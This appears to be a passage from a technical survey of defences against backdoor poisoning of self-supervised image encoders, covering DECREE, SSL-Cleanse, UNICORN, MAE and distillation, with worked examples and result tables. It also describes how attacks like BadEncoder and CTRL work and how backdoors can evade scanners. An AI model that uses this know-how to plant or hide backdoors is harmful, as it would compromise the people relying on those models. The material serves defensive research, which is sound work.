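Using strong alterations against backdoors is an idea from supervised learning. *Towards Understanding How Self-training Tolerates Data Backdoor Poisoning* (2023) argues that varied alterations make it harder for a network to overfit to features that are easy to learn but bad, such as a trigger. It studies self-training, in which a model trained on some labelled images labels the rest. That process alone didn't remove the backdoor, so the paper tests alterations such as rotation, blur and CutOut, which blanks out part of a picture. The black boxes in the i-CutMix experiment amount to CutOut and had almost no effect, so a strong alteration isn't always useful against a patch.

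Zhang and colleagues showed that the standard image augmentations in self-supervised training already weaken faint triggers that resemble them, but not triggers designed to differ from them.

Another approach is based on differential privacy, which limits how much any one training example can influence a model. Tejankar and colleagues chose i-CutMix instead because strong alterations such as CutMix had been more effective in earlier supervised work.

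### Do masked autoencoders resist poisoning?

Changing the training method might avoid the problem. A masked autoencoder (MAE) hides part of a picture, encodes the rest, and trains a second network, the decoder, to restore the missing pixels. It never has to give two altered copies of a picture similar embeddings, the step that Saha and colleagues blame for the success of their patch attack. In *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, their MAE encoder resisted the attack.

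However, their comparison varied several things at once. The MAE encoder was a ViT-B transformer that they fine-tuned, whereas the contrastive encoders were ResNet-18 networks with linear probes. Fine-tuning alone can weaken a backdoor. In Tejankar and colleagues' tests of an undefended MoCo-v3 encoder, it reduced the number of triggered images classified as the target class from 1,709 to 686.

Tejankar and colleagues therefore compared undefended MAE with MoCo-v3 protected by PatchSearch and i-CutMix. They used ViT-B and fine-tuning for both, poisoned 0.5% of the training data, and averaged the results over four target classes.

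| Labelled data for fine-tuning | Encoder | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with trigger | Triggered images sent to the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | MAE, undefended | 65.7% | 53.8% | 98 |
| 1% | MoCo-v3, defended | 78.2% | 76.8% | 17 |
| 10% | MAE, undefended | 84.0% | 75.6% | 40 |
| 10% | MoCo-v3, defended | 84.9% | 83.0% | 11 |

The defended MoCo-v3 was better on every measure, although MAE nearly matched its clean accuracy with 10% of the labels. MAE also caught up as labels increased when the official ImageNet encoders, trained without planted poison, were compared. It was 13 percentage points behind with 1% of the labels, about one point behind with 10%, and slightly ahead with all of them. A developer with few labels would therefore lose accuracy by choosing MAE for its resistance to poisoning.

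The table helps a developer choose between the two, but it doesn't show whether MAE is inherently resistant to poisoning, because only MoCo-v3 had a defence. The 686 images for the undefended, fine-tuned MoCo-v3 are a fairer comparison with MAE's 98. Both models use the same architecture and seem to use the same amount of labelled data, although the 686 is an average over ten target classes. On this evidence, fine-tuning and architecture explain only part of the gap.

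The trigger also made MAE misclassify more images, mostly into classes the attacker hadn't chosen. With 1% of the labels, the trigger lowered accuracy by 12 percentage points, or about 600 of the 5,000 test images, but the number classified as the target class rose by only about 80.

Pan and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results support the claim for patch triggers but qualify it for others. They trained only a final layer on MAE's embeddings, so fine-tuning can't explain the outcome. With MAE, the checkerboard caused 83 test images to be classified as the target class and the coloured square 104, compared with 70 for a clean encoder. SimCLR's counts were 403 and 434. MAE also had the highest clean accuracy of the four methods, so its resistance wasn't merely the result of poor learning, as Jigsaw's and RotNet's may have been. But CTRL, which doesn't use a patch, succeeded against MAE 15.9% of the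 time, ten times the clean encoder's rate. Training to restore hidden pixels may still reward the encoder for linking a trigger to what usually surrounds it.

Resistance to poisoned data doesn't protect MAE against someone who tampers with its weights. *Backdoor Attacks in the Supply Chain of Masked Image Modeling* (2022) is about backdoors in this family of encoders.

### Suppression leaves no evidence

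An owner who trains with i-CutMix or MAE doesn't need to find the poisoned images, and so avoids the mistakes a filter can make, but never learns whether there was an attack. Tejankar and colleagues point out that a filter such as PatchSearch yields images that a person can check and trace to their source. If all the poisoned images came from one website, the owner could remove everything else from that site.

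The poison also stays in the dataset, so another team that trains on the same images with an ordinary method would get the full backdoor (34.5% instead of 4.9% in the MoCo-v3 case). An owner who wants both the evidence and the protection can filter first and then train with i-CutMix.

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Platonic Defense* that people who download an encoder typically have no access to its pretraining data or procedure, so they usually can't filter the data or change the training. A provider who filtered the data could at least publish the images it removed, but one who relied on i-CutMix would have no poisoned images to show.

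## Scanning an encoder by searching for one universal trigger

Someone who downloads an encoder can use its weights to search for a trigger. This search, known as trigger inversion, starts with a random pattern and adds it to clean pictures. It measures how far the encoder's output is from what a backdoor would produce, then adjusts the pattern to reduce the gap. If a very small pattern is enough to produce roughly that output, the encoder probably has a backdoor.

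### Trigger inversion on classifiers

The scanner Neural Cleanse made trigger inversion a standard method for classifiers. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Cleanse*, describe a trigger by a pattern *t*, which gives a colour for every pixel, and a mask *m*, which sets how much of each pixel the pattern replaces. A mask value of 0 leaves the pixel alone and a value of 1 replaces it completely. Stamping the trigger on a picture *x* gives

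$$x' = (1-m)\,x + m\,t$$

The scanner then picks one of the classifier's labels, *y*, and searches for the mask and pattern that minimise

$$\ell\big(y, C(x')\big) + \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1$$

Here *C* is the classifier, and ℓ is its error if every stamped picture should be labeled *y*. The term ‖*m*‖₁ is the sum of the mask's values and measures the trigger's size. The scanner adjusts the weight λ during the search so that the pattern makes *C* label more than 99% of the clean pictures as *y*.

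In a clean classifier, a pattern that makes every picture register as a stop sign has to be large, because it must outweigh whatever each picture shows. A backdoored classifier already responds to the attacker's trigger, so the smallest pattern that works is no larger than that trigger. The scanner repeats the search for every label and looks for one whose pattern is unusually small. It scores each label by dividing the pattern's distance from the median size by 1.4826 times the median of all such distances. If the median size is 100 and the median distance is 15, a label with a pattern of size 20 scores 80/22.2 = 3.6, well above the threshold of 2. In the 2019 experiments, six backdoored classifiers all scored above 3 and their clean counterparts all scored below 2.

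The search doesn't have to recover the attacker's trigger. In one face recogniser, the attacker's trigger was a square of 3,481 pixels, but Wang and colleagues found a pattern of size 311 in a different part of the picture that set off the same backdoor.

Computing the error ℓ requires a label *y*, which an encoder doesn't have. A defender could target a particular embedding instead, but there are infinitely many, and only the attacker knows which one the backdoor targets. The outlier test also doesn't work, since it compares the patterns for different labels of the same model.

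### A region that one small pattern can reach

DECREE, which Feng and colleagues introduced in 2023, does not need a target. It tests whether one small pattern can move all pictures to the same place in embedding space, wherever that is. The premise is that a backdoored encoder has a dense region into which one small pattern can move any picture's embedding, and that a clean encoder has no such region.

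The main evidence is their similarity measurement on CIFAR-10 pictures. With the attacker's trigger added, average similarity was 0.99 in a backdoored encoder and 0.29 in a clean one. This shows that the dense region exists in the backdoored encoder. It is weaker evidence that clean encoders lack one, because the attacker did not design the trigger to work on them, and some other small pattern might work.

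A large enough pattern makes the embeddings of stamped pictures nearly identical with any encoder. If the pattern replaces the whole picture, all the stamped pictures are the same and their similarity is 1. The premise is therefore about how small the pattern can be, and DECREE tests it by finding the smallest one that has this effect.

### The search and the threshold

DECREE stamps a mask and pattern on a batch of *N* clean pictures with the same formula as Neural Cleanse. It then solves

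$$\min_{m,\,t}\ \lVert m\rVert_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{p=1}^{N}\sum_{q=1}^{N}\cos\big(f(x'_p),\, f(x'_q)\big) > 0.99$$

where *f* is the encoder and *x*′ₚ and *x*′_q are two stamped pictures. The sum covers every pair in the batch, including each picture with itself, which hardly affects the average in a batch of 128. The encoder's weights stay fixed throughout, and only the mask and pattern change.

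The 2023 paper prints the stamping formula with *m* and 1 − *m* swapped, so a mask value of 0 replaces the pixel. This must be a slip, because a mask of zeros would then replace every picture with the same pattern, giving a similarity of 1 at a size of 0, and every encoder would look backdoored.

DECREE divides the size of the mask by the largest size a picture can have, so that encoders that take pictures of different sizes can be compared. It flags an encoder if this normalised size is below 0.1. DECREE needs a fixed threshold because it gets only one pattern per encoder and can't compare labels within one model, as Neural Cleanse does.

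A 32 by 32 pixel colour picture contains 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 colour values. If one of these values is 200 and the pattern's value at that point is 40, a mask of 0.25 gives 0.75 × 200 + 0.25 × 40 = 160, and a mask of 1 gives 40. Suppose the search tries a solid 6 by 6 square on pictures of a bird, a ship and a truck. In a backdoored encoder, the three pairs of altered pictures might have similarities of 0.996, 0.992 and 0.991. The average is 0.993, so the square meets the condition. It replaces 6 × 6 × 3 = 108 values, so its normalised size is 108/3,072 = 0.035, which is small enough for DECREE to flag the encoder.

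In a clean encoder, the same square might leave the similarities at 0.31, 0.24 and 0.29, and the search would have to enlarge it. If the smallest square that works is 20 by 20, the normalised size is 1,200/3,072 = 0.39 and the encoder passes.

The example counts each mask value three times, once per colour, so the normalised size is the share of the picture that the pattern replaces. Feng and colleagues don't state this explicitly, but it fits their explanation of the next results. They used white squares of five sizes as triggers, trained five backdoored encoders for each size, and averaged the sizes that the search found.

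| Attacker's trigger | Share of the picture | Normalised size found |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 2.4% | 0.012 |
| 7 × 7 | 4.8% | 0.014 |
| 10 × 10 | 9.8% | 0.037 |
| 12 × 12 | 14.0% | 0.044 |
| 14 × 14 | 19.1% | 0.049 |

The pattern found was always much smaller than the trigger, which they attribute to the encoder learning only part of the trigger. They therefore argue that 0.1 is a safe threshold, since a trigger covering more than a fifth of the picture would be too noticeable to use.

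Besides the trigger's size, the margin depends on its colour and texture. A green or purple 10 by 10 square gave a normalised size of about 0.08, more than twice that of a white one, while a square of random texture gave only 0.016. Moving the white square to the centre or another corner made little difference.

### Results on 444 encoders

Feng and colleagues tested DECREE on 111 clean and 333 backdoored encoders. Most of the backdoored encoders were made with the BadEncoder attack. The rest were CLIP encoders poisoned with pictures that contained the trigger and had captions naming the target, such as "a photo of a truck".

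| Attack | Training data of the original encoder | Backdoored encoders caught | Clean encoders flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | CIFAR-10 or ImageNet | 261 of 261 | 2 of 87 |
| BadEncoder | CLIP's image-text pairs | 36 of 36 | 0 of 12 |
| Poisoned captions | CLIP's image-text pairs | 33 of 36 | 0 of 12 |

DECREE correctly classified 439 of the 444 encoders, or 98.9%. The paper's summary figures range from 97.7% to 99.1% because it calculates accuracy separately for each source of targets, using the same clean encoders each time.

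The three misses all targeted captions about the digit one. Feng and colleagues point out that the attacker used many different captions, so the triggered pictures had several targets and were less concentrated than with a single reference image. A slightly higher threshold would have caught them, but a defender would have to know the type of attack to choose it. Both false alarms were networks trained on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the smallest architecture in the test. Evidently, a small pattern can override everything else in a picture even when the encoder is clean, so a low score doesn't prove that anyone planted a backdoor.

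The backdoors in the 333 encoders were also fairly similar. The attacker's trigger was a white square in the bottom right corner, and the target was always a priority sign, a digit one or a truck. The test included encoders attacked with BadEncoder only if the attack success rate was at least 99%, and encoders attacked through poisoned captions only if a separate measure showed a strong backdoor. The results therefore show that DECREE reliably finds strong backdoors of this type, but they provide little evidence about how well it finds weak ones.

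Liu and Zhang got similar results in 2025 when they used BadEncoder on the image encoders of two vision-language models. All the normalised sizes were below 0.1, though their own attack, BadVision, gave 0.220 and 0.498.

### Running time and choice of pictures

DECREE took about 16 seconds to scan a ResNet-18 and 20 to scan a ResNet-34. For the same encoders, Neural Cleanse took 5 to 10 minutes and ABS took 3 to 6, and both first needed a classifier that took about an hour to train. DECREE is faster because it searches for one pattern per encoder instead of one per label.

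In this comparison, the older scanners also did well, with ABS detecting every backdoor and Neural Cleanse missing one. But Feng and colleagues had given them a classifier for house numbers, the task that contained the attacker's target. DECREE's main advantage is that the defender doesn't have to guess this task.

DECREE needs some clean pictures, normally 1,000 from the encoder's own training set, but the number hardly matters. The average normalised trigger size for a backdoored CIFAR-10 encoder was 0.034 with 50 pictures and 0.037 with 1,000.

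The pictures can also come from another dataset, which is important for a defender who has only the weights. Feng and colleagues scanned CIFAR-10 encoders with pictures from STL-10 and could still clearly separate the clean encoders from the backdoored ones. This is a fairly easy test, because the two datasets mostly show the same kinds of objects. The CLIP results are better evidence, because OpenAI never released CLIP's training data, so the defender had to use other pictures. It makes sense that the choice of pictures matters little, because a universal trigger has to work on any picture the attacker puts it on.

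When the scan flags an encoder, it also gives the defender a pattern to inspect. In backdoored encoders, the patterns tended to cluster near the corner where the attacker had put the white square, while in clean encoders they were scattered over the whole picture. The scan doesn't identify the target class, but a user of CLIP can stamp the pattern on pictures and see which caption they match. Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, found the target this way before repairing the encoder.

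### Triggers that are not static or universal

Feng and colleagues limit their claims to triggers that are static (the pattern is the same in every picture) and universal (the pattern works on pictures of every class except the target).

The similarity condition depends on the trigger being universal. Suppose a trigger works on only half of the pictures, and pairs of affected pictures have a similarity of 0.99 while all other pairs stay at 0.29. A quarter of the pairs consist of two affected pictures, so the average is 0.25 × 0.99 + 0.75 × 0.29 = 0.47. The attacker's trigger falls far short of the condition, even though it works perfectly on half of the classes. The search can succeed only if it finds a different pattern that also affects the other half.

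A trigger that changes from picture to picture is difficult for a different reason, since DECREE looks for a single mask and pattern. Feng and colleagues concluded in 2023 that such triggers hardly work against self-supervised encoders, but later attacks contradict this. When they replaced BadEncoder's white square with a slight warping of the picture, or with a faint pattern computed separately for each picture, the attack succeeded only about 10% of the time on ten classes, no better than chance. However, Zhang and colleagues' invisible trigger succeeded about 99% of the time in 2024, and *DSBA* (2026) describes an attack with changing triggers whose normalised sizes were all above 0.1.

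Scanners for classifiers have the same weakness. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) observed in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* that existing inversion methods assume a static pattern of pixels, so they miss triggers such as changes in a picture's style.

The dense region may also be absent when the defender scans the encoder. In *Poison-then-Hide*, Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors that stay dormant until the user fine-tunes the encoder. DECREE flagged none of the five models they scanned before fine-tuning and none of the five they scanned afterwards. An attacker who knows about DECREE can also train the encoder so that its embeddings of triggered pictures are less similar to each other, though this somewhat lowers the attack success rate.

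### Poisoned encoders with a looser cluster

Feng and colleagues also scanned encoders backdoored by poisoning unlabelled images. DECREE caught CorruptEncoder, with a normalised size of about 0.08, but missed SSL-Backdoor and CTRL, which both scored about 0.23. Feng and colleagues attribute the first miss to SSL-Backdoor's success rate, which was below 10%, while they had designed DECREE for attacks that succeed more than 99% of the time. They attribute the second to CTRL's trigger covering the whole image, since they had designed DECREE for patches.

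The geometry of the embeddings suggests a reason that applies to both. An attack works once triggered pictures cross into the target class, but DECREE detects it only if their embeddings nearly coincide. Li and colleagues' simplified model of CTRL, in which the trigger contributes a share α of a triggered picture's embedding, shows how different these requirements are. Suppose that ordinary pictures have an average similarity of 0.22 to each other, that the trigger's embedding is at right angles to theirs, and that all these vectors have length 1. Two triggered pictures then have an average similarity of about

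$$\frac{0.22\,(1-\alpha)^2 + \alpha^2}{(1-\alpha)^2 + \alpha^2}$$

This value is 0.61 if the trigger and the picture contribute equally, 0.95 if the trigger contributes 80%, and 0.99 only when the trigger contributes about 90%. A classifier may assign the target label much earlier. In the worked example with birds and trucks, the classifier labeled a bird as a truck after 53% of the distance.

A backdoor can therefore work well even if the attacker's trigger doesn't meet DECREE's condition. The search then has to enlarge the pattern until it obscures the images, much as it would in a clean encoder, and the score is above 0.1.

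Weight tampering is easier for DECREE to detect because it makes the encoder erase the differences between triggered pictures. SSL-Backdoor and CTRL don't train the encoder to do this. CorruptEncoder's unrelated backgrounds may teach the encoder to ignore everything in a picture except the trigger, which would explain why DECREE detected it.

A whole-image trigger can be harder to find because the search penalises every pixel it changes. If a trigger mixes 20% noise into the entire picture, a mask that copies it has to be 0.2 everywhere, which gives a normalised size of 0.2, twice the threshold. But the search needs only a small pattern that reaches the same region, and Abdelraheem and colleagues found that one can exist. They poisoned two versions of CLIP's image encoder, the smaller ViT-B/32 and the larger ViT-L/14, with different triggers and then scanned them.

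| Trigger | Normalised size, ViT-B/32 | Normalised size, ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean encoder) | 0.147 | 0.301 |
| Patch of random noise | 0.021 | 0.019 |
| 20% noise over the whole image | 0.044 | 0.036 |
| Slight warping of the whole image | 0.092 | 0.044 |

All the backdoored encoders scored below 0.1, including those with whole-image triggers. For the 20% noise trigger, the search found a pattern less than a quarter of the size needed to copy it. The poisoned images varied in content, but their captions all mentioned a banana. The captions therefore acted like a label and moved the embeddings of unrelated images closer together, as weight tampering does.

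These results suggest that a whole-image trigger doesn't by itself prevent DECREE from detecting a backdoor, and that DECREE may have missed CTRL mainly because CTRL's triggered pictures were too spread out. The evidence is indirect, since CTRL and the CLIP attacks also differ in their training data, encoders and triggers. DECREE doesn't find every backdoor planted through captions either. Abdelraheem and colleagues note that it misses BadCLIP, whose trigger is a patch.

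The table also shows a weakness of the fixed threshold. The larger clean encoder scored twice as high as the smaller one, and the smaller encoder with the warping trigger came within 0.01 of passing. Abdelraheem and colleagues compared each suspect with a clean encoder of the same architecture, which makes the difference easier to see, but someone scanning an unfamiliar encoder may not have a clean one for comparison.

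Lowering the required similarity from 0.99 to, say, 0.9 would make looser clusters easier to find. But it would also let smaller patterns meet the condition in clean encoders, so the defender would need a new size threshold. Alternatively, the defender could cluster ordinary pictures and use those clusters as search targets in place of the missing labels.

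## Scanning an encoder cluster by cluster

Zheng and colleagues proposed the scanner SSL-Cleanse in 2023 and revised it in 2024. It uses clusters of ordinary, unlabelled pictures as search targets, on the premise that these clusters can stand in for classes and that a backdoor makes the attacker's target cluster unusually easy to reach.

Because the scanner has a pattern for every cluster, it can compare patterns within one encoder and doesn't need a fixed threshold like DECREE's. The embeddings of triggered pictures also only need to be close to the target cluster, not nearly identical to each other. In principle, this makes SSL-Cleanse better suited to detecting SSL-Backdoor and CTRL, which DECREE missed.

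### Estimating the number of clusters

K-means needs to know the number of clusters, *k*, in advance, and a defender with unlabelled pictures may not know how many kinds of thing they show. SSL-Cleanse estimates *k* from silhouette scores, a standard measure of how well a clustering fits. For picture *i*, let *a*ᵢ be its average distance to the other pictures in its cluster, and *b*ᵢ its average distance to the pictures in the nearest other cluster. Its silhouette score is

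$$s_i = \frac{b_i - a_i}{\max(a_i,\, b_i)}$$

A picture at an average distance of 0.2 from its own cluster and 0.8 from the nearest other cluster scores 0.75. If the distances are 0.5 and 0.6, the score is 0.17. A picture that lies closer to another cluster than to its own has a negative score. The defender runs k-means with many values of *k* and averages the scores for each value.

As *k* increases, the average should rise while extra clusters separate different kinds of picture, then level off once they only split pictures of the same kind. The bend in this curve is called the knee, and the value of *k* there is the estimate. On ImageNet-100, which has 100 classes, looking for the knee directly gave an estimate of 20.

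A small bump in the curve can cause this kind of error. Suppose the average scores for 10, 20, 30 and 40 clusters are 0.20, 0.29, 0.28 and 0.33 (invented figures). The curve seems to level off at 20 but then rises again. SSL-Cleanse corrects the estimate with a sliding window, which combines neighbouring points so that a single bump has less influence. In this example, averaging three points at a time gives 0.26 and then 0.30, which removes the false knee.

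An estimate of 20 clusters would put five classes in each on average, and the centre of such a cluster may be far from the attacker's target. If the five classes have embeddings at right angles, each has a cosine similarity of only 1/√5 = 0.45 to the centre, so even a trigger that moved every picture exactly onto the Rottweilers would seem to miss the cluster. K-means tends to merge similar classes, such as several breeds of dog, which makes the problem milder. If the five classes have a similarity of 0.5 to each other, their similarity to the centre rises to 0.77.

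Using too many clusters harms the search less than using too few, since each centre still represents one kind of picture. PatchSearch deliberately uses 1,000 clusters for the same 100 classes. But SSL-Cleanse searches for triggers separately for each cluster, so extra clusters increase its computing time.

### Two triggers for each cluster

After clustering the pictures, SSL-Cleanse searches for two triggers per cluster, one with the smallest possible area and one with the smallest possible magnitude. In outline, both searches adjust a mask *m* and a pattern *t* to minimise

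$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{p=1}^{N} d\big(f(x'_p),\, c_j\big) + \lambda S$$

Here *x*′ₚ is a picture with the candidate trigger, *f* is the encoder, *c*ⱼ is the centre of cluster *j*, and *d* is the distance between *f*(*x*′ₚ) and *c*ⱼ. *S* is the trigger's area in one search and its magnitude in the other, and λ is the weight of the penalty on *S*.

No single measure of size would suit every trigger. A 5 by 5 patch on a 32 by 32 picture covers only 2.4% of the area, but it can change the pixels under it from black to white. A whole-image trigger might change each colour value by only 3 on a scale of 0 to 255, or 1.2% of the scale. A search for small areas would penalise this second trigger as heavily as possible, but a search for small magnitudes can find it.

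An encoder with 100 clusters needs 200 searches, two per cluster. If each took the 16 seconds that DECREE's single search took on a ResNet-18, the scan would take about 53 minutes, not counting clustering.

### Looking for an outlier

SSL-Cleanse then tests whether any cluster's trigger is unusually small compared with the others. The calculation below follows Neural Cleanse's version of the test, with its threshold of 2, and uses invented trigger sizes for nine clusters:

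| Cluster | Trigger size (invented) | Distance from the median |
|---|---|---|
| A | 22 | 78 |
| B | 85 | 15 |
| C | 88 | 12 |
| D | 94 | 6 |
| E | 100 | 0 |
| F | 104 | 4 |
| G | 107 | 7 |
| H | 112 | 12 |
| I | 118 | 18 |

The median size is 100. The distances from it, in order, are 0, 4, 6, 7, 12, 12, 15, 18 and 78, so their median is 12. Multiplying this by 1.4826 gives 17.8, which estimates the standard deviation if most of the sizes follow a normal distribution. Cluster A scores 78/17.8 = 4.4 and stands out clearly. Cluster B scores 0.8 and cluster I scores 1.0. Cluster I would not suggest a backdoor at any score, because its trigger is larger than the median.

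The result depends on how much trigger sizes vary among the other clusters. Suppose those sizes were 40, 60, 85, 100, 120, 135, 150 and 170. The median would still be 100, but the median distance would rise to 40 and cluster A's score would fall to 1.3. The scan would miss the backdoor even though cluster A's trigger was no larger than before.

### Results on 1,200 encoders

Zheng and colleagues evaluated SSL-Cleanse on 1,200 encoders and several datasets. On ImageNet-100, its detection success rate averaged 82.2%. That is useful for a dataset with 100 classes and no labels, but many errors remain. DECREE achieved 98.9% on its own test set, which was probably easier because it consisted mostly of strong BadEncoder backdoors.

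How much a user should trust a warning depends on the false alarm rate and on how common backdoors are. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 in 100 downloaded encoders has a backdoor and that the scanner flags 10% of clean encoders. With a detection rate of 82.2%, the scanner would flag 82 encoders with backdoors and 990 without out of every 10,000, so only about one warning in 13 would be correct. A warning could still be a reason to inspect the trigger, but it would be weak grounds for accusing the provider.

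### Targets that match no cluster

The defender's pictures determine which clusters exist, and the attacker's target may not belong to any of them. For example, BadEncoder can make an encoder trained on CIFAR-10 embed triggered pictures near a priority sign. Clustering CIFAR-10 pictures gives groups of birds, ships and trucks, but no group of traffic signs, so the triggered pictures land in a dense region that contains no cluster centre.

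The scan may still work if one centre is much closer to that region than the others. The attacker's trigger would move pictures most of the way to that centre, and a slightly larger pattern might move them the rest of the way. If the region is about equally far from several centres, no cluster will stand out. DECREE avoids this problem because its search has no target. A defender using SSL-Cleanse could add pictures from other sources, such as road scenes and food, but would have to guess which subjects an attacker might choose. This is easier than guessing the attacker's task when scanning classifiers, since the extra pictures need no labels.

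K-means may also split the target class, for example into close-ups of Rottweilers and Rottweilers on lawns. The trigger may then make several clusters easy to reach, but the outlier test can still work if there are not too many of them. If clusters B, C and D in the invented list also had small triggers, of sizes 26, 30 and 34, cluster A would still score 2.9. If cluster E also had a trigger of size 38, more than half of the clusters would be easy to reach, the median would fall to 38, and cluster A would score only 0.7. With 100 clusters, a target class split into three or four is therefore unlikely to defeat the test on its own.

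### Clean clusters that are easy to reach

A clean encoder can have one cluster that is easier to reach than the rest. For example, a cluster of pictures with a strong, simple texture might need only a small patch of that texture. Suppose the encoder in the invented list is clean and cluster A is such a cluster, with a trigger size of 60 instead of 22. Cluster A then scores 40/17.8 = 2.2, and the scanner raises a false alarm.

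Scanning more clusters makes a false alarm on a clean encoder more likely. If trigger sizes in a clean encoder followed a normal distribution, each cluster's trigger would have about a 2.3% chance of being more than two standard deviations smaller than the mean. If the clusters were also independent, at least one of ten would have a trigger this small in 21% of clean encoders, and at least one of 100 in 90%. Real trigger sizes are unlikely to follow these assumptions closely, so the percentages don't predict SSL-Cleanse's false alarm rate. But a threshold that works for ten clusters can be too low for 100, and running two searches per cluster gives a clean encoder more chances to be wrongly flagged.

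Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but makes the scan miss weaker backdoors. The defender can instead inspect the flagged trigger and the pictures in its cluster. A white square that moves unrelated pictures into a cluster of ships is more suspicious than a patch of feathers that moves them into a cluster of birds. This check is less useful for a faint whole-image trigger, which may look like noise whether it is a real backdoor or a false alarm.

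### UNICORN and more general triggers

SSL-Cleanse's two searches cover small triggers and faint ones, but a trigger can also be a photo filter or a slight warping of the picture. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, presented a method that also searches for the kind of change the attacker made. It describes a triggered picture as

$$\tilde{x} = \phi^{-1}\big((1-m)\,\phi(x) + m\,t\big)$$

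The function φ converts the picture *x* into another representation, and φ⁻¹ converts it back. If φ leaves the picture unchanged, the formula is the same as Neural Cleanse's stamping formula. With another φ, a change that affects every pixel may become a small, fixed change that the mask and pattern can describe. Because φ isn't known in advance, UNICORN trains one neural network to approximate φ and another to approximate φ⁻¹, while also adjusting the mask and pattern.

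With so much freedom, the search could find a change that fools the model but is unrelated to the backdoor. UNICORN therefore requires that the two networks together return an ordinary picture almost unchanged, that the mask covers less than 10% of the new representation, and that the triggered picture still looks like the original.

A further constraint on the search concerns the model's internal activations. Wang and colleagues argue that a small part of these activations responds to the trigger and determines the answer, whatever the rest contain. When they kept that part in a backdoored classifier and replaced the rest with activations from random clean pictures, the classifier still chose the target label 95.32% of the time. When they removed the constraint from the search on another network, the average success rate of the recovered triggers fell from 94.25% to 64.56%.

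On classifiers, UNICORN detected backdoors with filter and warping triggers far better than Neural Cleanse did. Each scanner examined 20 clean models and 20 backdoored ones for each type of trigger. UNICORN caught all 20 backdoors with filter triggers and 18 of 20 with warping triggers, while Neural Cleanse caught two and eight, respectively. Both raised one false alarm among the 20 clean models.

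The test on encoders was much narrower. Wang and colleagues replaced labels with one reference picture of each target class, then searched for a trigger that made other pictures' embeddings similar to the reference picture's. They used BadEncoder to plant a backdoor triggered by a white square in an encoder trained on CIFAR-10, then measured success on STL-10 classifiers.

| Target class | Attack success, attacker's trigger | Attack success, recovered trigger |
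|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 98.92% | 99.92% |
| Truck | 99.81% | 99.75% |
| Horse | 94.88% | 91.35% |

The recovered triggers worked almost as well as the real ones, and in the example the paper shows, the recovered patch is similar to the real one and in the same corner. But the experiment started from the attacker's own target classes, so it shows only that UNICORN can recover a patch when the target is already known. It doesn't show how often UNICORN would flag a clean encoder. It also doesn't test filter or warping triggers on encoders, the triggers for which UNICORN's more general search should matter most.

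A defender who doesn't know the target would need a reference picture for every candidate. A single picture can also represent its class poorly, as Jia and colleagues found when two of their three truck pictures failed as references. Cluster centres might work better, because each averages many pictures and needs no label. Combining SSL-Cleanse's clusters with UNICORN's search would produce a scanner that covers more types of trigger, but it would still have the problems of missing targets and naturally easy clusters. Each search would also require training two networks.

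UNICORN's assumption about activations may fit BadEncoder better than it fits CTRL, which leaves more of the image's own features in the embedding. Requiring the trigger to work regardless of those features could make the search reject CTRL's real trigger.

### Encoder scanners since 2025

Work since SSL-Cleanse includes another scheme for detecting backdoors in self-supervised models, *DBSSL* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2025). Other recent methods check individual pictures rather than the encoder as a whole. *DeDe* (2024) uses a decoder, a network trained to turn embeddings back into pictures. DEFUSE (Chen and colleagues, August 2026) also reconstructs pictures from embeddings, and BackdoorIDS (Huang and colleagues, March 2026), like the other two, works while the encoder is in use. These methods don't need a cluster for the attacker's target, but they can only reveal a backdoor when someone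 submits a picture that contains the trigger.

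## Copying the encoder into a clean one by distillation

A defender who suspects that a downloaded encoder has a backdoor may still be able to keep its useful behaviour through distillation, which trains a new network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of an existing one, the teacher. If the suspect encoder is the teacher and all the training images are clean, the student sees how the teacher represents dogs and trucks but not how it responds to the trigger. The premise is that the student will therefore learn the useful behaviour and not the backdoor.

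Distillation can fail because nothing in the training penalises the student for responding to the trigger. A student that matches the teacher on every clean image can also match it on triggered ones. If the student has to copy the teacher's features closely, it may also learn the features that detect the trigger, since ordinary pictures can activate them slightly. For example, a patch of bright sky can slightly activate a feature that detects a white square.

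### Copying the similarities between pictures

Ordinary distillation compares the class probabilities that two classifiers give an image. An encoder has no classes, so the defence in *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* uses CompRess, an existing method that compares similarities. CompRess picks random pictures as anchors and measures how similar the teacher's embedding of a new picture is to its embedding of each anchor. It converts these similarities into probabilities *p*ⱼ that add up to 1. The student's embedding of the new picture, compared with the same anchor embeddings, gives probabilities *q*ⱼ. Training then reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two:

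$$\sum_j p_j \log\frac{p_j}{q_j}$$

Suppose the anchors are a dog, a truck and a ship, and the new picture is a beagle. If the teacher's probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the student's are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the divergence is 0.20. It falls to 0 when the two sets match, which the student can achieve without copying any of the teacher's inner layers.

Saha and colleagues tested distillation on MoCo v2 encoders trained on ImageNet-100 with 1% of the images poisoned. They trained the student on a clean subset of the same dataset. The last two columns show how many of 4,950 images the classifier wrongly put in the target class.

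| Encoder | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with trigger | Errors, clean images | Errors, triggered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on clean data | 49.9% | 47.0% | 23.0 | 22.8 |
| Poisoned | 50.1% | 31.8% | 26.2 | 1,683.2 |
| Student, 25% of the data | 44.6% | 42.0% | 34.5 | 37.9 |
| Student, 10% of the data | 38.3% | 35.7% | 40.5 | 44.8 |
| Student, 5% of the data | 32.1% | 29.4% | 41.0 | 53.7 |

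The backdoor almost disappeared even with the smallest subset. The students put nearly as many clean images as triggered ones into the target class, so most of the remaining errors don't come from the trigger. The trigger lowered the students' accuracy by less than three percentage points, about as much as it did for the encoder trained on clean data.

The distilled encoder is safe but less accurate than the poisoned one, especially when the defender has few trusted images. A student trained on a quarter of ImageNet-100, about 32,000 trusted images, was 5.5 points less accurate, and one trained on 5% of the data was 18 points less accurate.

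### Choosing a teacher, a student and a loss

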